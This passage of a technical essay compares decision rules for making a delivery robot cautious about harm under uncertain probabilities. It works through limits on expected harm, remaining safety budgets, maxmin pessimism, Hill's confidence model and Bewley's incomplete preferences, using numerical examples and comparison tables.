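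The sum can also return in how an algorithm enforces a limit on harm. Apart from a smoothing term, LAMBDA maximises the best-case reward minus a weight times the worst-case harm, and raises the weight whenever the worst-case harm is over the limit. At any fixed weight, this is the split agent's formula. That does little damage while the weight is only a tool for finding a policy within the limit. But if a designer froze the weight and treated it as the agent's real trade-off between reward and harm, the agent would choose dominated acts just as the split agent does.

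### When the worst cases differ

Some agents are pessimistic about reward as well as harm. In a robust constrained problem, the agent maximises its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case harm within the limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines each worst case separately over the same set of environments, so the environment that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for harm. The set of priors is usually rectangular because methods that work backward from later states need rectangularity to define a worst case (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

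When the probabilities are known, a limit on harm can normally be replaced by a penalty for harm that gives the same best achievable result. An agent with a limit therefore has an exchange rate between reward and harm, though the rate changes with the problem. Ma and colleagues proved that this equivalence can fail in robust problems, using a counterexample with two states, two actions and one unknown probability. Methods that search for the right penalty may therefore miss the best permitted policy. Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm that works with the limits directly. In a simulated grid world, it stayed within the worst-case limit, while a method that ignored uncertainty could exceed it.

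This result supports the claim that the agent has no exchange rate between safety and performance, because there may be no single rate that reproduces its choices. But evaluating each value by its own worst case still leaves out hedging between them. Act h, for example, has a worst-case safety of 2 and a worst-case performance of 2, although its total value is 10 on either floor. If the agent requires at least 2 units of safety, it prefers a guaranteed 2 of safety and 3 of performance to h, even though the guaranteed option has half the total value.

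### Plans that use up the limit

A limit on expected harm can make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose the robot will reach junction A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A risky shortcut there has an expected harm of 0.2, no other part of the route is dangerous, and the limit is 0.12. In advance, the plan to take the shortcut is within the limit, since its worst-case expected harm is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. But if the robot reaches A and applies the same limit again, it must reject the shortcut, because the expected harm is now 0.2.

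This can lose the robot a lot of reward. Suppose the shortcut earns 10, the route through A earns nothing without it, and a different route safely earns 3. The robot chooses the route through A because even in the worst case it expects to earn 0.4 × 10 = 4. It then refuses the shortcut if it gets the chance, so it earns nothing whatever happens.

The same thing happens if the robot knows that the probability is 0.6, so ambiguity isn't the cause. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, pointed out the problem for known probabilities. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe his example. An agent may be in a bad state at most 12.5% of the time. Half the time, it ends up in a branch where it is in a bad state 20% of the time, whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between action a, which pays $10 per step, and action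 b, which pays $20 per step but puts it in a bad state 10% of the time. In advance, b is forbidden, because the agent would be in a bad state (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15% of the time overall. Once the agent has avoided the bad branch, b looks acceptable at 10%.

The remedy Chong and colleagues describe is to carry the remaining safety budget forward:

remaining limit = (original limit − expected harm from the other branches) / probability of reaching this state

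In Haviv's example, the other branch contributes 10%, which leaves a limit of (12.5% − 10%) / 0.5 = 5%, so the agent still rejects b. The robot's remaining limit at A is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2, so it can take the shortcut as planned. It must calculate this limit with the same probability it used to approve the plan. If it used 0.4 instead of 0.6, it would allow a harm of 0.3 at A, and its overall expected harm could reach 0.18.

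Chong and colleagues admit that Haviv would probably not have been satisfied. The agent in the example rejects b because of a danger it has already escaped. This gives up consequentialism, as Hanany and Klibanoff's method did for ambiguity-averse agents. The remaining budget can also become absurdly large. In another of Chong and colleagues' examples, a person wants to limit the expected frequency of being broke to 30%, and can keep it at 20% if they don't win the lottery. If the chance of winning is 1%, the remaining limit after a win is 0.3 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2, or 1,020%. The limit therefore allows a winner to squander everything because winning was so unlikely.

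Haviv preferred a limit that must hold on every possible path, not only on average. But no policy meets such a limit in his own example, because the bad branch exceeds it whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what the agent's decisions can affect. The agent would then plan to choose b and stick to it. For the robot, a separate limit of 0.12 at A would rule out the shortcut from the start.

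| How the robot applies the limit | Route it chooses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| To the whole plan, then afresh at A | Through A | It refuses the shortcut and earns nothing |
| To the whole plan, with a remaining budget | Through A | It takes the shortcut if it reaches A and earns 10 |
| Separately at A, from the start | The safe route | It earns 3 |

Later work has made both remedies practical. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) solves Haviv's example by carrying forward a "risk-to-go". *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) shows that the agent can again plan by working backward if the state includes the remaining limit. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets a budget that the agent may never exceed on any path. Its policies depend on the current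 state and the harm so far, so the task becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

SOOPER also keeps a budget, but a stricter one. It counts the harm the robot has already done and the harm that may still come, and gives no credit for branches where the robot would have done no harm. At A, it would switch to the fallback because 0.2 exceeds 0.12. It plans with the same rule, so it would take this switch into account when choosing a route.

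## Which designs give caution about safety, and at what price?

At least five designs can make a robot careful without the split agent's formula. A designer can set a limit on harm, give harm more weight, make the robot pessimistic about total value, have it use a larger set of priors for more important decisions, or have it act only when acting is better under every prior.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between an urgent job and a routine job worth a certain 30. On the urgent job, delivering on time is worth 100 and has a chance between 45% and 55%. Hurting somebody is worth −1,000 and has a chance between 0% and 2%. Every combination of the two chances is plausible.

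| How the robot scores the urgent job | Chance of harm from 0% to 2% | Known 1% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the midpoints | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Pessimism about total value | 45 − 20 = 25 | 45 − 10 = 35 |
| Split agent | 55 − 20 = 35 | 55 − 10 = 45 |

The uniform pessimist takes the routine job when the chance of harm is unknown and the urgent job when the chance is a known 1%. The other two agents take the urgent job in both cases. The split agent is less careful than the uniform pessimist because its optimism about the delivery offsets half of its pessimism about harm.

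### A heavier or steeper loss

The simplest design is an expected utility maximiser with a larger penalty for harm. If the penalty is L, the urgent job is worth 50 − 0.01 × L at the midpoints, so the robot refuses it when L is above 2,000. At L = 2,500 the job scores 25, the same score the pessimist gives it.

But the score is also 25 when the chance of harm is a known 1%. Because the expected loss is the same, no penalty makes the robot refuse the job with the unknown chance and accept the one with the known chance. This design ignores how well the evidence supports a probability. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) gives a medical example. A doctor's best guess is that each of two patients has a 2/3 chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for one patient, but the evidence conflicts for the other. An expected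 utility maximiser must recommend the same treatment for both, but it seems reasonable to be more cautious with the second patient.

An inflated penalty also distorts choices that involve no uncertainty. If the designer thinks an injury is as bad as losing 1,000 units of performance, a robot with a penalty of 2,500 will give up 2,000 units to prevent an injury that would otherwise be certain, twice as much as the designer thinks it should.

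A designer could curve the robot's utility instead. If the robot ranks sure outcomes by total value, its utility must be an increasing function of that total:

utility = φ(safety + performance)

With φ(x) = −e^(−x/1000), the urgent job is worth about as much as a sure 32, compared with 40 for a risk-neutral robot. Most of the reduction comes from the possible injury, because the curve matters more for large losses. But the curve treats a gamble over safety the same as an equally large gamble over performance, because φ is applied only to the sum of safety and performance.

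To be more risk-averse about safety in particular, the robot has to apply a curved function to its safety score before adding performance. Suppose hurting n people counts as a loss of 1,000 × n². The robot then prefers a 2% chance of hurting one person to a 1% chance of hurting two, because the expected losses are 20 and 40. It will also give up 1,000 units of performance to prevent a first injury and 3,000 to prevent a second. This trade-off is right only if the designer thinks the second injury is three times as bad as the first. The curve makes no difference in the urgent job, where the robot can hurt at most one person.

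The utility function can also make one value depend on the other. For example, on-time delivery could be worth nothing if somebody gets hurt. This lowers the urgent job's score by at most 1, since the chance of harm at the midpoint is only 1%.

Every robot of this kind passes all the coherence tests if we judge it by its own utility function. But it can't respond to how little anyone knows about the chance of harm.

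### One pessimistic attitude, with more doubt about harm

The uniform pessimist does respond to this. It scores the urgent job 15 units below the midpoint value. Doubt about harm accounts for 10 of those units and doubt about the delivery for 5, although the robot has the same attitude to both. It is more careful about harm because total value varies more across the plausible chances of harm than across those of delivery.

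The drawback is pessimism about performance. If the chance of an on-time delivery could be anything from 0% to 100%, the urgent job would score −20, and the robot would refuse it mainly because the delivery might be late. More delivery records would reduce this problem. If they narrowed the range to 49–51%, the job would score 29, and almost all the remaining caution would be about harm.

Choosing the range takes judgment as well as data. Hill points out that after a million draws from an urn, half of them black, the data still don't strictly rule out any proportion of black balls except none and all. Somebody has to discard the implausible proportions, and how many they discard depends partly on how cautious they want to be. An engineer who reports a range of 0% to 2% may be describing the evidence or adding a safety margin. If the range already includes a margin and the designer adds another,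 the robot will be cautious twice for the same reason.

The pessimist also uses the same range for every decision. Hill objects that a person who knows nothing about an urn would have to be as cautious with $1 at stake as with $1 billion.

### Caution that grows with the stakes

In *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013), a regional governor allows a factory to be built near some farmland, relying on an estimate that the chance of its fumes reaching the crops is at most 1 in 100,000. The governor then considers using the site for genetically modified maize. The chance of pollen reaching the farms is the same, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times greater. The governor isn't sure enough of the estimate to rely on it this time.

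Hill's principle is that the more important a decision is, the more confident an agent must be in a belief to use it. The model represents confidence by a family of sets of priors, one inside another. If a statement about probabilities is true under every prior in a large set, the agent is very confident in it. If it is true only throughout a small set, the agent believes it with less confidence. A function D, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, picks a larger set when the stakes are higher:

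score of f = the lowest expected utility of f over the priors in D(stakes of f)

In the version that Hill develops in detail, an act's stakes depend on its worst possible outcome.

Hill illustrates the governor's choices with an urn of a million red and blue balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 balls are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are.

| Bet | If blue | If red | Worst case with at most 10 red | Worst case with at most 10,000 red |
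|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10,000 | −$1 million | $9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large | $10 million | −$1 billion | $9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

The governor can accept the small bet by trusting the advisers, but refuse the large bet by relying only on what is certain. A maxmin agent with one set of priors has to accept both or refuse both, because multiplying the payoffs by a thousand multiplies the score by a thousand.

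Under this model, the robot could use its best estimates (1% for harm and 50% for an on-time delivery) when the worst possible outcome is −10 or better, the full ranges when it is −500 or worse, and narrower ranges when it is between those values. It would score the urgent job at 25. If the same delivery couldn't hurt anybody, the robot would score it at 50, while the uniform pessimist would score it at 45.

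Of the rules here that still weigh harm against performance, this one comes closest to what the designer wanted. The robot is pessimistic when somebody could get hurt and neutral when only performance is at stake. But it doesn't have both attitudes at once. In the urgent job it is also pessimistic about the delivery, because the rule assigns stakes to the act as a whole.

People seem to behave somewhat like this. *Disentangling Drivers of Ambiguity Attitudes* (Abdellaoui, Hill and Akella, 2024) reports experimental evidence that people's attitudes to ambiguity depend on the stakes.

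### Who decides what is important?

Hill proposes that, for public decisions, experts supply the nested sets and policymakers choose the cautiousness coefficient. To separate evidence from caution in the same way for the robot, engineers could report a 95% confidence interval and a wider 99% interval for the chance of harm, and the designer could decide which jobs require the wider one.

The designer also has to define the stakes, and some reasonable definitions make the robot incoherent. Defining them by the worst outcome avoids this problem. If f is better than g in every state, f's worst outcome is also better, so the robot evaluates f with the same set of priors or a smaller one. f's lowest expected utility is therefore higher than g's.

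Hill also mentions measuring stakes by the gap between an act's best and worst outcomes. For the urgent job this gap is 1,100. Suppose the robot uses its best estimates for gaps up to 1,100 and the full ranges once the gap reaches 1,101. Now suppose the job improves by 1 unit in every state and 1 more for an on-time delivery. The gap grows to 1,101 and the score falls from 40 to 1 + 45.45 − 20 = 26.45, so the robot prefers the original job even though it is worse in every state.

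Another possibility on Hill's list is to use the worst outcome of any option on offer. Applied to the maxmin version of the model, this can make preferences go in a circle. Take the harmless delivery, a sure 47, and the urgent job with a bonus of 21 in every state:

| Choice | Ranges the robot uses | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless delivery or sure 47 | Best estimates | 50 beats 47 |
| Sure 47 or urgent job with bonus | Full ranges | 47 beats 46 |
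| Urgent job with bonus or harmless delivery | Full ranges | 46 beats 45 |

A trader could charge the robot 0.5 for each swap and lead it around this circle repeatedly.

So the stakes should be measured separately for each act and should never rise when the act's outcomes improve. An act's worst outcome is a measure that meets both conditions, but almost anything a robot does near people could conceivably injure someone. If every act has a worst outcome of −1,000, the robot always uses the full ranges and becomes a uniform pessimist. Hill's list includes a more useful measure, the probability that the act's outcome falls below some threshold, which also never rises when outcomes improve.

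Dividing up a decision causes a different problem. Suppose someone offers the robot the urgent job in 100 shares. Each share earns 1 if the delivery is on time and loses 10 if somebody gets hurt, and the robot can take a sure 0.3 instead of each share. The robot considers each share unimportant, values it at 0.4 and accepts it. It ends up with the whole job, even though it would have chosen a sure 30 over the whole job. If it then treats the whole job as one important decision, it will trade the job for a sure 26, which is 4 less than it would have got by refusing every share.

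Hill argues that the confidence model is not vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The agent has separate prices for buying and selling a bet. If every set of priors contains the best estimate, the agent never buys a bet for more than its value under that estimate, and never sells it for less. The robot lost money because it bought the shares as separate bets but sold the job by comparing whole positions. A robot that always considered everything it held would have stopped buying shares as its possible loss grew. It is harder to make a fleet of 100 robots consider their combined position when each makes a small decision and all have the same faulty brakes.

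The measure of stakes also depends on which harms the robot recognizes as possible. If it fails to notice that a job could injure someone, it leaves out the injury and also uses narrow ranges for everything else. The designer should therefore classify jobs by their possible harm in advance where feasible.

### When importance changes partway through a plan

Suppose the robot will soon see whether a hall is crowded or empty, each with a known 50% chance. If the hall is crowded, the robot has to cross it, with the usual unknown chance of hurting somebody. If the hall is empty, the robot can choose between the harmless delivery and a sure 47.

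| When the robot evaluates its choice in the empty hall | Harmless delivery | Sure 47 |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, when an injury is still possible | 45 | 47 |
| After seeing that the hall is empty | 50 | 47 |

The robot plans in advance to take the sure 47. When it sees the empty hall, it switches to the delivery, although it has learned nothing about the chance of delivering on time. The uniform pessimist takes the 47 at both points, so this reversal comes from the change in stakes.

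A trader can exploit the robot. If the robot starts with a plan to make the delivery, it will pay 0.5 to change the plan to the sure 47. If the hall is empty, it will then pay another 1 to change back. Compared with keeping its original plan, it ends up 1.5 worse off if the hall is empty and 0.5 worse off if the hall is crowded. A robot that foresaw the second trade could refuse the first, but its preferences would still change.

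The designer could fix the stakes at the start of each task. The robot would then keep its plan, but it would be cautious even in a hall it found empty, because people could have been there. The same objection applies to carrying forward an unused safety budget.

Hill (2018) doesn't try to solve this kind of problem, and argues that the model's advantages under severe uncertainty outweigh it. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes that an agent with new information should keep the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and give up only those it is less confident in. That rule is sensible for revising beliefs, but it doesn't help here because the robot's beliefs about the delivery haven't changed.

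### A limit on harm

A limit can give the robot both attitudes the designer wanted. Suppose the robot may not take any job whose expected harm could exceed 15 units. When the chance of harm is unknown, this rules out the urgent job, because its expected harm could be as high as 20. When the chance is known to be 1%, the job is allowed. Among the permitted jobs, the robot can be as optimistic about performance as the designer likes.

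The drawback is that the robot ignores how much is at stake on each side of the limit. It would refuse the urgent job even if an on-time delivery were worth 100,000. Once it has accepted the job with a known 1% chance of injury, it would also cause 5 units of minor damage in every state to gain 1 unit of performance, because expected harm would be only 15, still within the limit. This would lower total value by 4 in every state. If the designer includes harm in the reward to prevent this, the robot needs an exchange rate between harm and performance and a single attitude to the total. Limits on expected harm can also disrupt plans, as in the example of the robot's shortcut.

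### Acting only when every prior agrees

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* gives up completeness. On this approach, the robot prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected total value under every prior. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers.

The urgent job's expected value ranges from 25 to 55, while the routine job is worth a sure 30, so the robot has no preference between them. If the routine job is the status quo, the robot keeps doing it. If the chance of harm is known to be 1%, the urgent job's expected value ranges from 35 to 45. That whole range is above 30, so the robot switches to the urgent job.

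But inertia favors whatever the robot is already doing. If it has started the urgent job, it will continue unless someone offers it more than 55, even though the chance of harm could be 2%. This design is therefore cautious about safety only if the designer makes the safe option the default.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares Bewley's rule with its opposite, under which one act is at least as good as another if at least one prior supports it. Bewley's rule gives transitive but incomplete preferences, while the opposite rule gives complete preferences that may not be transitive. The difference matters if a programmer treats "no preference" as a tie. A robot with a sure 31 might then swap it for the urgent job, and the urgent job for a sure 30, a loss that inertia prevents.

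A robot that follows Bewley's rule also never comes to prefer abandoning its plan, provided no other plan was better when it chose. If some piece of news made it prefer a different act under every updated prior, then a plan to switch on hearing that news would have been better from the start.

The drawback is indecision, which gets worse as the ranges widen. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) combines this approach with the confidence model, so that an agent lacks a preference exactly when its confidence falls short of what the stakes require. A robot like this could make low-stakes decisions itself and ask a person about high-stakes ones, if someone is available to answer.

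### When the outcomes themselves have no ranking

Bewley's robot still ranks every sure outcome by total value. A designer who has no exact exchange rate between safety and performance might also want to leave some trade-offs between them unranked. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes a problem with this kind of incompleteness.

Mira likes marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra one as much as the last and is neutral about risk. She has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four of either kind in exchange for two of the other. Now she can toss a fair coin. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. Lederman derives a preference for the coin toss as follows:

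1. A fair gamble that wins or loses four matchsticks is as good to Mira as no gamble, and so is one with marbles. Combining them gives a four-sided die, with one side for each gain and loss, that is also as good as no gamble.
2. Add four marbles to the side that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the side that loses marbles. The die is now better than no gamble.
3. Two sides now gain four marbles, and one of these also loses four matchsticks. Together they are as good as gaining four marbles for two matchsticks. The other two sides are as good as gaining four matchsticks for two marbles.

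The improved die is therefore as good as the coin toss, so Mira must prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has. But she doesn't prefer either result of the toss to what she has. This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The derivation relies on the independence axiom, so Mira has to give up either that axiom or Negative Dominance.

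Bewley's robot doesn't have this problem. It ranks all sure outcomes, so Negative Dominance requires only that it not prefer a gamble whose best result is no better than the other gamble's worst.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that the conflict remains even when an agent has rough exchange rates, meaning that it accepts some trade-offs and has no preference about others. Lederman also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance, but it has to weaken independence.

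*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses Negative Dominance to argue against incomplete rankings of people's lives. It also describes a reply that weakens the principle. On this reply, it may be enough that every acceptable way of completing the ranking makes some result of the preferred gamble better than some result of the other, even if they aren't the same results each time.

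This reply is convincing for a designer who is merely unsure of the exchange rate between safety and performance. Gaining 4 units of safety for 2 of performance is worthwhile if a unit of safety is worth more than half a unit of performance. Gaining 4 units of performance for 2 of safety is worthwhile if a unit of safety is worth less than 2 units of performance. Whatever the exchange rate, at least one of the trades is good, and a coin toss between them has a positive expected value. The reply is less convincing if the designer believes no exchange rate is correct.

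### The designs compared

In the table below, "dominance" means statewise dominance in total value, except that the entry for expected utility uses that rule's own penalty for harm. "Keeps its plans" means the robot sticks to its plans while considering only what can still happen. The entries for Bewley's rule assume that the robot ranks all sure outcomes and treats its current plan as the status quo.

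| Design | Complete and transitive | Satisfies dominance | Keeps its plans | Avoids sure loss | Distinguishes known from unknown chances of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a heavier loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pessimism about total value | Yes | Yes | Only with a rectangular set of priors | Only with a rectangular set of priors | Yes |
| Confidence model | If each act has its own stakes | If better outcomes never raise the stakes | Not if the stakes can change | Not if the stakes can change | Yes, when the stakes are high |
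| Limit on worst-case harm | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bewley's rule | Transitive only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split agent | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
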